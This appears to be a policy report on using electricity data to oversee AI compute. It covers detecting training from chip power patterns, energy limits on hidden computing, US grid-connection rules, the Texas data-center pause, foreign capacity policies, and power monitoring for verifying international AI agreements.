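Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when few chips are training. Rahman and Tajdari's program detected 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. Suppose an inspector uses it on 1,000 chips, of which ten are training. It would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The inspector could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

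A newer method checks whether a chip's supply current matches the work its operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an H200 while it was idle and while it ran inference, then used those recordings, with no examples of training, to build a detector that flags anything that differs from them. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

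That false-alarm record is limited evidence, because the chip was busy for only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The experiment also used only one chip and one small model. An alarm means the work was undeclared, which could include a harmless program the operator forgot to list.

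The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When idle time was missing from the recordings, the detector was in alarm almost all the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. Kimpson found that other flaws could make the detector miss training without raising any false alarms. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings and then run known training on the chip to check that the detector responds.

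Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published detectors to the new recordings. When the model was processing prompts, one detector flagged every window as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Differences in the two teams' recording equipment may partly explain these errors. Still, a detector that works well in one laboratory needs testing on each new chip and workload before anyone relies on it.

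*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reported that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari published their 3.06% false-alarm rate in June, and Kimpson's chip measurements followed in November. No one has yet published a false-alarm rate measured at a whole data center.

### Where the beat could mislead an inspector

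The facility results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. The training model uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues have not compared their inference model with recordings of real services. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than the simulated inference, the false alarm rate will exceed 1%. Anyone deploying a detector would need to set its threshold using recordings from the site during periods known to be free of training.

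Their measurements on a single Nvidia A100 are inconclusive. The beat changed the chip's power by only about 0.4%, compared with 30% in Ko and Zhu's model. The researchers attribute the small change to the lack of other chips to exchange results with, so the large drop should appear only in a cluster. They plan to test that explanation directly by recording a multi-chip training run with an external meter.

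Other computing can also draw power in a regular cycle. Ansari argues that power data alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Tests by Kimpson and colleagues support this. They simulated five loads that train no model, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, a power controller and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Their three more elaborate detection rules flagged each load as training in at least 97% of traces. Large batches of inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model, could cause the same error.

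An agreement might allow fine-tuning or small training runs, which also produce beats. The detector can find a beat, but an inspector would still need the operator's records to establish which job caused it and whether the agreement allowed that job.

Some training may produce a weaker beat in power use, or none. The study covers only runs whose chips all work in step, at a frequency within the range it searches. Its simulations did not include reinforcement learning, which may not produce the same pattern while a model is generating its attempts.

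Batteries could remove the beat before it reaches the meter by supplying extra power during each burst of computing and recharging during the exchange. Operators have a good reason to install them, because they protect the grid from rapid swings in load, and both Colossus sites already have large batteries. Rules meant to limit these swings could therefore make AI sites harder to monitor.

Kimpson and colleagues tested electrical equipment that suppresses 90% to 100% of the fluctuation at particular frequencies near 1 Hz, and detection fell to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate a battery that flattens the load completely. An inspector can get around such a battery by placing the meter between it and the chips. Metering the battery itself also works, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the fluctuation. If the batteries are inside the server racks, the meter has to go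 there too, which operators may resist.

### Total energy as a limit on computing

Total energy gives an inspector only a loose limit on the amount of computing, because the energy per operation varies so much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found a range from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of 25. The number format made the most difference. Within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values the chip was multiplying.

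*TokenJoule* (2026), a model of the energy that language models use, has a similar spread. It lists 0.70 picojoules for each 16-bit matrix operation on an A100 and 12.97 for each 16-bit vector operation. A meter records only total energy, so it can't show either figure.

The energy paper asks how much undeclared computing could go unnoticed when an operator declares some work and an inspector knows the total energy. Two things limit it:

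- **Energy:** the hidden work can use only the energy that the inspector might attribute to declared work or overhead. Dividing that energy by the lowest possible cost per operation gives the most operations it could support.
- **Chip time:** the hidden work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

The smaller of these two amounts is the limit. The researchers express it as a fraction of all the computing the chip could do in the period if it used the declared work's number format. The fraction can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format.

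| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most computing that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as the AI calculations tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

The 1.16 figure is a worst case that may be impossible to reach in practice. In a demonstration on an A100, the researchers hid computing equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work could have used. The true limit for this first case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

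The lower rows depend on information that inspectors can't yet get. Re-running the declared work is useful only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for measuring it independently is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. Their measurements came from the chip's own energy counter, whereas a meter outside the building would include cooling and conversion losses, which would loosen the limit further.

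Applying these fractions to the 100 MW site gives only a rough sense of scale, because the experiments used A100s and the site has H100s. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the site's chips could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 61 days. A fraction of 0.41 would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold, and 0.059 would be 1.7 × 10²⁵, which is above the European Union's. These counts can include operations that would teach a model nothing, such as multiplying zeros, which used the least energy in the experiments.

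An estimate that assumes typical efficiency, such as 113 GWh of IT energy for 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, is reasonable for an honest operator but is weak evidence against one who is trying to mislead.

### Using the two measurements together

An inspector could combine the pattern and the total in this order:

1. **Place the meter** on the cables that feed the servers, between any batteries and the chips.
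2. **Record** at least two readings a second, or four if the meter filters out fast changes.
3. **Set the threshold** using a supervised period without training, and list any equipment with a regular cycle.
4. **Score each five-minute window** and combine the results over a day.
5. **Ask the operator to explain an alarm**, and check the answer against job records.
6. **Add up the energy** for the days on which the beat was present, then convert it into an estimate of compute.

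In a hypothetical example, an operator declares that a site with H100s runs only inference. The meter then records a regular rise and fall in power draw for 40 days, with an average of 95 MW over that period.

- **IT power:** 95 MW ÷ 1.3 = 73 MW
- **IT energy:** 73 MW × 960 hours = about 70 GWh
- **Estimated compute:** 70 ÷ 113 × 10²⁶ = about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This assumes that the whole load was one training run in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilization. The result is six times the European threshold but below California's. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the compute would double to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed California's threshold. The inspector would need the operator's records or access to the chips to find out which format the run used.

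## Sharing out scarce grid capacity

In much of the United States, the wait for a grid connection now determines which AI sites open and when. Utilities, grid operators and state officials control that wait. They care about cost and reliability, and their rules don't distinguish training from other computing. But their decisions affect how much computing developers can switch on in a given year, and developers must give them information that no AI regulator collects.

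### How a site gets connected

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a given place by a given date. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid to find lines and transformers it would overload. If there are any, the developer has to wait for upgrades, which can take years. The developer signs a contract, puts up money, and gets power when the equipment is ready, often one building at a time. In most regional grids, the utility makes the formal request to the grid operator on the developer's behalf, according to *Understanding FERC's Large Load Orders*, a summary by the clean-energy nonprofit RMI.

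Besides lines and transformers, a region needs enough power plants to meet demand in its hottest and coldest hours. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, buys commitments from power plants in capacity auctions. Its latest auction, for 2028/29, fell 6.8 GW short of what PJM says it needs, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*.

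Requests for grid capacity far exceed what anyone will build because applying has been cheap. A developer with one project can apply in several places and keep whichever offer comes first, so the same 500 MW may appear in three queues. Other developers have no tenant or chips and hope that a place in the queue will raise the value of their land. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* points out that projected load growth far outstrips the supply of chips, which suggests that much of that growth can't happen on schedule.

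Texas has the most extreme queue. In August 2026 it held more than 1,800 projects totaling 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. The state's record demand is 91 GW (Casper (2026), *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The queue had doubled since January. The roughly 427 GW for data centers is more than three times the capacity of all data centers operating worldwide. Public Utility Commission chair Thomas Gleeson said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

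If planners build for every speculative request, other customers pay for lines that nobody uses, but if they discount the requests too heavily, the region runs short of capacity. PJM's 2025 forecast has peak demand growing by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The accuracy of the growth forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the data-center figure.

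### FERC's orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules for large loads within 60 days or propose better ones. FERC wanted clearer and faster studies, protection for other customers from upgrade costs, rules for sites with their own generators, new services for sites that can cut their load, and joint studies of a site and the power plants near it. Texas runs its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority, so the orders don't apply there.

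Several of FERC's suggestions target duplicate requests. RMI's summary lists requirements that applicants pay deposits or meet milestones, and disclosure rules that would reveal when two utilities have requested capacity for the same customer. FERC suggested applying the rules to new facilities above 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts, and finishing each study in 60 to 90 days.

The operators filed their proposals in November. *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that the proposals share common tools but that there is no single set of national rules. FERC also did not address a large part of the problem. It oversees transmission costs between utilities, while the states decide what households and data centers pay on their bills and where anyone may build. Even under a strict FERC rule, households could still pay if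 a state commission spreads the same cost over every customer.

### Deposits and minimum payments

A tariff is a utility's official list of prices and terms. Large-load tariffs add conditions for very big customers, typically a security deposit, a minimum contract length, and a minimum payment whether or not the customer uses the power. State regulators approved 29 such tariffs in 2025, and 77 more were pending across 36 states, according to industry figures that Mondaq cites. These figures don't show whether the tariffs work.

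Deposits filter out applicants without money. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* explains that most large loads had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, to enter Texas's first group study. A 1 GW request would need $50 million, which is a serious obstacle for someone who holds only an option on land but trivial for a company about to fill the site with chips. Abilene's first building, with its chips, cost about $26 million per megawatt of facility power, so a deposit at this rate would have added 0.2% to the cost.

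The terms for refunding a developer's security matter as much as the amount. Under draft Texas rules, a developer that withdrew would get back only 20% of the security left after paying the utility's costs, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). If that security is the same $50,000 per megawatt, a 100 MW project would recover at most $1 million of its $5 million. The prospect of losing at least $4 million discourages speculative applications, but it also gives developers already in the queue a reason to stay. Legislators and developers objected, and the commission may allow larger refunds.

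Minimum payments discourage companies from requesting more capacity than they need. In 2025, AEP Ohio, a utility serving the Columbus area, began charging new data centers for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A company that reserved 1,000 MW and never drew more than 350 MW would pay for 850 MW. AEP Ohio reported that its queue of data-center requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This is the clearest sign that such terms work, although the company's figures don't show how many of the projects that left the queue were speculative and how many moved to another utility or to on-site gas.

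A contract with a minimum payment is better evidence of a site's power than a press release is, because the site's owner loses money by exaggerating in the contract.

Sharing out capacity also requires a rule for who pays for upgrades. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, proposes to share upgrade costs across the region only up to a limit, which Holland & Knight gives as $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. If a 1 GW site needed $200 million of new lines, the region would pay $25 million and the site would pay the other $175 million over as long as 40 years. The $25 million limit applies to any request above 50 MW, so the largest sites would get the least help per megawatt.

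Congress has taken up the same dispute in section 2107 of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. At least in the September text, the section's rule on common ownership and phased projects would count five 40 MW phases as one 200 MW load. The rule works only if regulators can find out who owns each phase, and holding companies make that difficult.

### Connecting early, in part or on condition

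A site can often start sooner if it accepts less than full service. Utilities usually offer firm service, which gives a customer the same claim on the grid as everyone else, but they can't promise it until the upgrades are finished. Grid operators are adding services with weaker guarantees.

| Service | What the site gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim network service (PJM) | Power before the upgrades are ready, with cuts when the grid is short; becomes firm later | Proposed |
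| Non-firm contract demand (PJM) | A permanent connection that loses power before firm customers do | Proposed |
| Firm contract demand (PJM) | A guaranteed amount for part of the site, with the rest from its own generators or non-firm service | Proposed |
| Conditional large-load service (SPP) | Power for up to seven years while the customer arranges firm service | Approved June 2026 |
| Price-adaptive service (SPP) | Power for one to ten years, except when local prices exceed $25 per megawatt-hour | Proposed |

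SPP's conditional service is the furthest along. Utility Dive reports that the grid operator can cut a site's power when lines are congested or in an emergency, and in exchange the site doesn't have to wait for new lines or power plants. The service builds on a study process that FERC approved in January. SPP says this process takes 90 days for a load that comes with new or planned generation.

Firm contract demand suits a site that mostly powers itself. Mondaq gives the example of a 500 MW data center with 450 MW of its own generation. If the data center reserves only the remaining 50 MW from the grid, it pays transmission charges on 50 MW instead of 500, which could save tens of millions of dollars a year. It also has to install equipment that stops it from drawing more than it reserved.

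PJM would require a site on one of the new services to cut its load within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, longer than many training runs, and a second failure would end it.

AI sites' ability to follow such instructions is mostly untested at scale. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power draw of 256 Nvidia chips by a quarter for three hours while keeping urgent jobs running. A frontier cluster has hundreds of times as many chips. Price-adaptive service looks more useful for bitcoin miners than for AI sites. An AI data center might earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or more than $1,100 per megawatt-hour, so a busy site would not choose to stop whenever electricity costs over $25 per megawatt-hour.

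SPP's technical conditions could also affect monitoring. Large loads there must send hourly load forecasts, accept remote disconnection, and limit changes in their power draw to 20 MW a minute, according to Climate Solutions Law. A 77 MW training run whose draw dips by 30% every second would swing by 23 MW each time. Read literally, the rule would require batteries or other equipment to smooth these swings, so a meter at the site's entrance would no longer show them.

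### Bringing new generation

Some regions now expect large customers to add supply to the grid as well as pay for their connections. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, proposes to make new supply a condition of firm service. In January 2026, the federal government and a group of governors asked for an emergency auction in PJM whose costs would fall on data centers that had neither bought new capacity nor agreed to be cut off, according to BIC Magazine's *DOE calls for an emergency power auction to build big power plants*.

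PJM then asked FERC in August for permission to cut off new loads of 50 MW or more before other customers if they hadn't secured their own supply by June 2027. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* adds that PJM would pay the affected sites half the penalty rate it applies to existing programs for cutting demand. PJM can't switch off an individual site itself and has to ask utilities and states to do it.

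A customer can sometimes free up existing capacity for data centers instead of building a power plant. For example, Google is funding a three-year scheme in which the company Voltus will pull together up to 100 MW from homes and businesses in PJM, according to T&D World.

Requiring developers to bring supply tends to delay their projects, because it is difficult to get turbines, permits and pipelines in time. Money rarely stops developers from meeting these conditions. PJM planned a one-time purchase of new supply with a price cap of $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, a megawatt of capacity costs about $203,000 a year, around 2% of what an AI data center might earn from it.

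The purchase was due to start on September 30, but PJM put it on hold after FERC objected to how PJM would divide the cost. Howland (2026), in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*, reports that the Energy Department backed FERC on October 7, apparently its first such filing in at least five years. The department wants PJM to divide the costs using updated load forecasts. It also wants a way to "continuously track" whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", so that the customers who caused the cost of new plants pay it.

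Meeting that request would require something close to an official version of the construction timelines that Epoch AI and SynMax assemble from images. PJM would need to know each project's expected size and opening date, and keep both up to date. A tracker built to allocate costs would be just as useful to an AI regulator that wanted warning of a large cluster. PJM said it would file a revised plan by October 29.

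The department based its argument on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump proclaimed on March 4, 2026. Seven large technology companies accepted it, promising to pay for all the new generation and grid upgrades their sites need, make minimum payments, invest in local communities, and, where feasible, offer their backup generators to the grid in emergencies. Several utilities have since joined.

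Nobody can enforce the Pledge, because it has no penalties and gives customers no right to sue. Mondaq predicted that regulators and consumer advocates would cite it anyway, against both signatories and non-signatories, and the Energy Department's filing is an early example. None of the Pledge's five commitments requires reporting, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a signatory has paid its share.

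### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to audit every data center in the connection process before any could move forward. ERCOT paused approvals to energize data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. It also paused Batch Zero, its first attempt to study large requests as a group.

In a batch study, ERCOT models all the eligible projects together and divides up what the grid can carry. A project may get everything it asked for, get part of it, or have to wait for the next batch, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). This is fairer than studying projects one by one, because the first applicant no longer takes all the spare capacity. Batching also makes false requests more harmful, because each one reduces the modeled capacity left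 for the others.

The audit therefore partly checks which applicants belong in the batch. ERCOT sorted them provisionally in September, and The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results.

| Group | Projects | Capacity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | ERCOT counts them as given in the study |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | They compete for what is left |
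| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW | They wait for a later batch |

The groups total 496.5 GW, so they are not a breakdown of the 474 GW reported in August. Three-fifths of the sorted capacity failed to qualify. This supports Gleeson's view that much of the queue won't materialize, though it doesn't prove that the capacity was speculative, because a real project can miss a deadline. The projects that qualified still total twice the state's record demand.

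The pause has delayed projects. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a warning from the research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that, according to ERCOT officials, the audit could also disrupt the grid's long-term load forecast. A separate freeze on environmental permits ended in mid-November, and some reporters took this to mean that the whole pause was over, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT has to report by December 10, and the commission plans to discuss the results a week later.

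The pause shows how much a connection decision can limit computing, even though slowing AI was not its purpose. A finished 1 GW site full of H100s would lose about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of potential training if the pause held it up from August 3 to December 10. That is roughly twenty times California's threshold. Few of the delayed projects were that close to opening.

The pause also doesn't cover every site in Texas. ERCOT confirms that a site with its own generators and no grid connection generally falls outside its process. About 50 Texas counties belong to other grids. Lawyers soon told clients in a hurry to look at both options. A long pause could push the best-funded developers toward on-site gas generation, which would leave the state with less information about them.

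### Singapore, Ireland, China and the UK

American regulators mostly set terms and let developers decide how much grid capacity to request. Four other governments have gone further by deciding how much computing to allow or where to put it.

Singapore rations capacity directly. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of limits on land and power, then reopened with a competition. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four bidders, chosen partly for efficiency and partly for their expected economic benefits. A second call, in December 2025, offered at least 200 MW. A frontier training cluster would have needed more than the entire first award, which was too small even for the 100 MW example site. Speculative requests are much less of a problem under this system because bidders must persuade officials that their projects deserve the capacity. But officials must judge value in advance,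 and rejected companies can build across the border in Malaysia.

Ireland sets conditions for connecting new data centers to the grid. Data centers use more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity, and for several years the grid operator in effect refused new ones around Dublin. Under a policy the energy regulator settled in December 2025, a new data center must provide generation or storage, on the site or nearby, to match the demand it requests. After a six-year grace period, it must also meet 80% of its yearly use with new renewable power from within Ireland. The generators must take part in the electricity market, so an Irish site with its own power plant stays visible to the grid operator, unlike an islanded site in Texas.

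China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan of 2022 steers data centers toward eight national hubs and ten clusters, several of them in western and northern provinces with cheap power. Planners expected the west to take work that can tolerate communication delays and the east to keep work that needs a quick reply. Training can tolerate such delays and much inference can't, so of these policies, this one comes closest to sorting sites by what they compute. Huawei's Horinger site lies in one of the clusters. But building where officials wanted did not guarantee customers, and Reuters reported in 2025 that many of the newer centers stood largely idle.

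The UK competes for projects through AI growth zones, where the government promises faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. A candidate zone normally has to show that it can reach at least 500 MW by 2030, which is about 1.5% of average British load on the ratios in Epoch AI's comparison of national grids. Choosing the zones gives officials a list of the country's future large sites years ahead. It also gives them an interest in seeing the sites succeed, which may make them reluctant to impose conditions later.

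Singapore is the only one of the four with anything like a national limit on new computing. It set the limit because of concerns about land, power and the climate. A company that is denied capacity there can still train the same model elsewhere.

### Should training come first or last?

The case for putting AI ahead of other customers rests on national competition. FERC says its June orders will help the country lead the global AI race. Willie Phillips, a former FERC chairman, said an earlier refusal to let an Amazon site take more power from a nuclear plant was a setback for national security. If a few months' lead in AI matters as much as they believe, it makes little sense to lose it by waiting five years for a transmission line. Delay is also expensive, because a gigawatt of idle chips ties up tens of billions of dollars.

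This is an argument for connecting AI sites faster, but a much weaker one for keeping them running in a shortage. A household that loses power in a heat wave may be in danger, while a training run can save its progress and continue the next day. If shortages stopped a 100-day run for 50 hours, it would finish about two days late. PJM's proposal to cut power to new data centers first follows this reasoning, although it applies to all of their computing. Customers may need inference immediately, so a more precise rule would stop training first.

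A rule that treats training and inference differently would depend on telling them apart. A cluster operator that wanted to keep its power would have reason to describe training as inference, or the reverse if training had priority, and the grid operator has no proven way to check. A simpler approach is for the grid operator to order a cut of a set number of megawatts and let the cluster operator choose what to stop, since it knows which jobs can wait.

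Some people want to use power limits to slow AI development itself. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to give lawmakers time to catch up with the technology. Supporters can point out that a grid connection is one of the few things a frontier developer needs from the state, and that officials can refuse it without inspecting any model. Refusing or postponing connections would slow development more than cutting power in emergencies, which would have almost no effect, as the two-day delay suggests.

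A moratorium would still be a clumsy tool because it blocks data centers for hospital records and video streaming along with those for training, and does nothing about sites that are already running. Companies can also get around it by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, training for longer, or building their own power plants. A state that acts alone mostly sends the projects to its neighbors. The information that comes with grid decisions is a stronger reason for AI overseers to take an interest in them.

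### What the records hold, and who can read them

Connection rules have produced better records of planned AI sites than any AI law has.

| Record | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection requests | Location, megawatts and date | The utility and grid operator; FERC wants public totals for each zone |
| Texas audit answers | Yearly and peak use, on-site generation, owners and controlling interests | ERCOT and the state commission |
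| Large-load contracts | Contracted peak demand and minimum payments | The parties, and often state regulators |
| Load forecasts in SPP | Expected draw, hour by hour | The transmission operator |
| PJM's proposed registry | Location, megawatts and whether the site brings its own supply | PJM and state governments |

The Texas audit involves the most disclosure. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists projected peak consumption, on-site generation, cooling technology, and who owns and controls the project. An overseer could use the ownership answers to identify who is behind a holding company, and the peak figures to estimate computing capacity while a building is still under construction. But the peak figures are the developer's own projections, and the ownership answers may not show who uses the computing capacity, so an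 accurate answer about Colossus 1 could leave out Anthropic.

Public versions reveal much less. FERC's proposed database would be searchable and list planned upgrades with their estimated costs, but it would show requests only in aggregate, according to Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*. In a zone with one enormous project, the total or the price of a new substation might still reveal that project. An outside analyst could use the listed upgrades to choose where to look with satellite imagery.

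Once a site is running, grid operators will also want live readings from it. RMI reports that standard agreements would cover remote disconnection and telemetry, the automatic sending of measurements. Control rooms usually collect such readings every few seconds. That is frequent enough to track a site's power draw through the day and add up its energy use, but not to show the rapid, regular power swings of a training run.

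Grid authorities, unlike an AI regulator, can withhold something the developer needs. Some Texas data centers ignored an earlier state survey on power and water, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. Under the new requirement, a project that doesn't comply will not be connected to the grid.

No American AI regulator has a right to see these answers, and the forms don't ask about chips or users. They could also ask for the planned number and type of chips and the main user. This would be little extra work for a developer, which already has to document its cooling system at that stage. The Texas legislature meets in January 2027, and Troutman Pepper Locke expects the commission to ask for more authority over data centers. Lawmakers could then require the commission to share the answers in confidence with whoever oversees frontier models.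 Sites without a grid connection would have to fill in the form too, because otherwise the developer of a site like Colossus 2 could avoid it by buying turbines.

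## Using power limits and power monitoring in international agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would need its own evidence that the other was complying. American grid operators can demand records from a data center because they control its connection, but a foreign government has no such leverage. Electricity use, however, is one of the few signs of large-scale computing that outsiders can sometimes estimate without permission.

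Researchers have drafted agreements of this kind and proposed many ways to verify them, but electricity is usually secondary. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. Four of the eight set numerical limits, stated in FLOP, FLOP per second or number of chips. None sets a limit in megawatts, and such limits appear to be rare or absent in other proposals from 2025 and 2026.

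### What an agreement could restrict

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names two kinds of violation that a state would want to detect. One is a training run that breaks the rules, for example by exceeding a FLOP limit. The other is a data center that breaks rules on size, number or location. An agreement could also cap a country's total capacity or require the country to switch off some chips.

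| Restriction | What power evidence can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | The most computing a site could have done, and perhaps whether it was training | The actual FLOP, and which model they went into |
| No undeclared data centers | A large load that no declared site explains | Whether the load is AI |
| A cap on capacity | Whether a known site stays under its cap | Capacity at sites nobody has found |
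| Chips switched off | Whether a site draws almost no power | Whether the owner has moved the chips |

Power monitoring provides its strongest evidence when chips are supposed to be off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would require owners to power down hardware when inspectors can't verify its use. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback for any agreement, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by metering power, without knowing the chip type, number format or utilization. The metering would have to cover the site's own generators and batteries as well as its grid connection.

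### The place of energy in the main proposals

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods and list energy monitoring, along with satellite images and customs data, among those a state can use with little or no consent from the country it suspects. Energy monitoring could be passive, using grid data obtained by espionage, or active, using devices that measure activity on the grid. They think a site's total energy use would give a reasonable estimate of its FLOP, but probably one accurate enough to catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

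The claim that this method is usable without consent seems optimistic, because espionage may fail and someone has to install the device on the other country's grid. Koopmanschap and Barten list utilities' cooperation as a condition for power monitoring. Counting chillers in satellite images requires no cooperation, so it is a more dependable way to estimate a foreign site's power, though much less precise.

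*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a narrower use for grid data. According to the report, the data reveals very little about what a site is computing but can help expose sites that a country left off its declared list. Inside a data center, the report proposes monitoring power in parallel with heat, sound and network traffic, so that someone who tampered with the chips would have to fool every sensor at once.

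The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects powerful AI built under current conditions to cause human extinction, prioritizes chips over data centers for verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI paper, gives several reasons: few companies make the chips, covert data centers may be hard to detect, and distributed training can let many sites act as one. According to the paper, training is difficult to distinguish from other work by power draw when a government is trying to hide it. In its March 2026 *Summary* of the paper, MIRI is more hopeful about cases where inspectors get temporary access to sample workloads. They could learn the power and network patterns of permitted work, then watch for those patterns from outside.

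Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, list power monitoring as one way to find existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine it with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and inspections. The chips they found would go to monitored facilities, and the treaty would prohibit any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives power meters the most specific technical role. It proposes six layers of verification, each meant to be capable of checking compliance by itself:

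1. Security features inside the chips.
2. Taps on the network between chips.
3. Sensors outside the chips, including power meters.
4. Programs for whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence work.

In the third layer, the operator declares its computing jobs and inspectors re-run random pieces of them on chips that both sides trust. The meters then help show whether the declared jobs account for everything the site did. Inspectors would look for jobs that run suspiciously slowly, chips that use more power than the jobs need, and meter readings that don't match the declared work. This method can't account for every operation, so it suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm.

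These proposals predate the 2026 experiments in detecting training from power readings. Those results suggest that the earlier doubts about workload classification were somewhat too strong, though none comes from a working data center where a government might be trying to evade the monitoring.

### Existing limits converted into megawatts

The four proposals with numerical limits would affect sites of very different sizes. One is Scher and colleagues' draft. The other three, all from 2025, are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table shows the facility power equivalent to each limit that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, based on H100s and the assumptions of the 100 MW example site.

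| Proposal | Strict limit | Facility power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | 0.03 MW |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.6 MW for 100 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 MW for 100 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 18 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 184 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 610 MW for 100 days |

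Newer chips would need less power, and 8-bit arithmetic would halve the figures for the FLOP limits, but the table still shows which limits outside observers could help to enforce. Satellite searches work reasonably well for sites above about 10 MW. The limits proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues correspond to smaller sites (sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 29 households), while those in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* correspond to sites above 10 MW.

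A limit on FLOP per second is the closest thing in these proposals to a power limit, because both restrict how fast a site can compute but not how long it runs. At 35% utilization, a cluster at the speed limit in *Keep the Future Human* would take about 11 months to reach that proposal's limit of 10²⁷ total FLOP. At the lower speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, the same run would take about nine years. A speed limit can therefore give inspectors months or years to notice a violation.

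### Megawatts, FLOP or chips

| | Limit in megawatts | Limit in FLOP | Limit in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking it** | Images give an estimate, and a meter gives the figure | Needs the developer's records or access to the chips | Inspectors can count, and factories have production records |
| **Drift as chips improve** | Permits more computing every year | None, though better algorithms get more from the same FLOP | None in H100-equivalents, but large in a plain count |
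| **Burden on other computing** | Falls on every server at the site | Falls only on training | Falls on everything that uses AI chips |
| **Staying below it** | Use several sites or train for longer | Stop just short, or understate the total | Spread the chips over small clusters |

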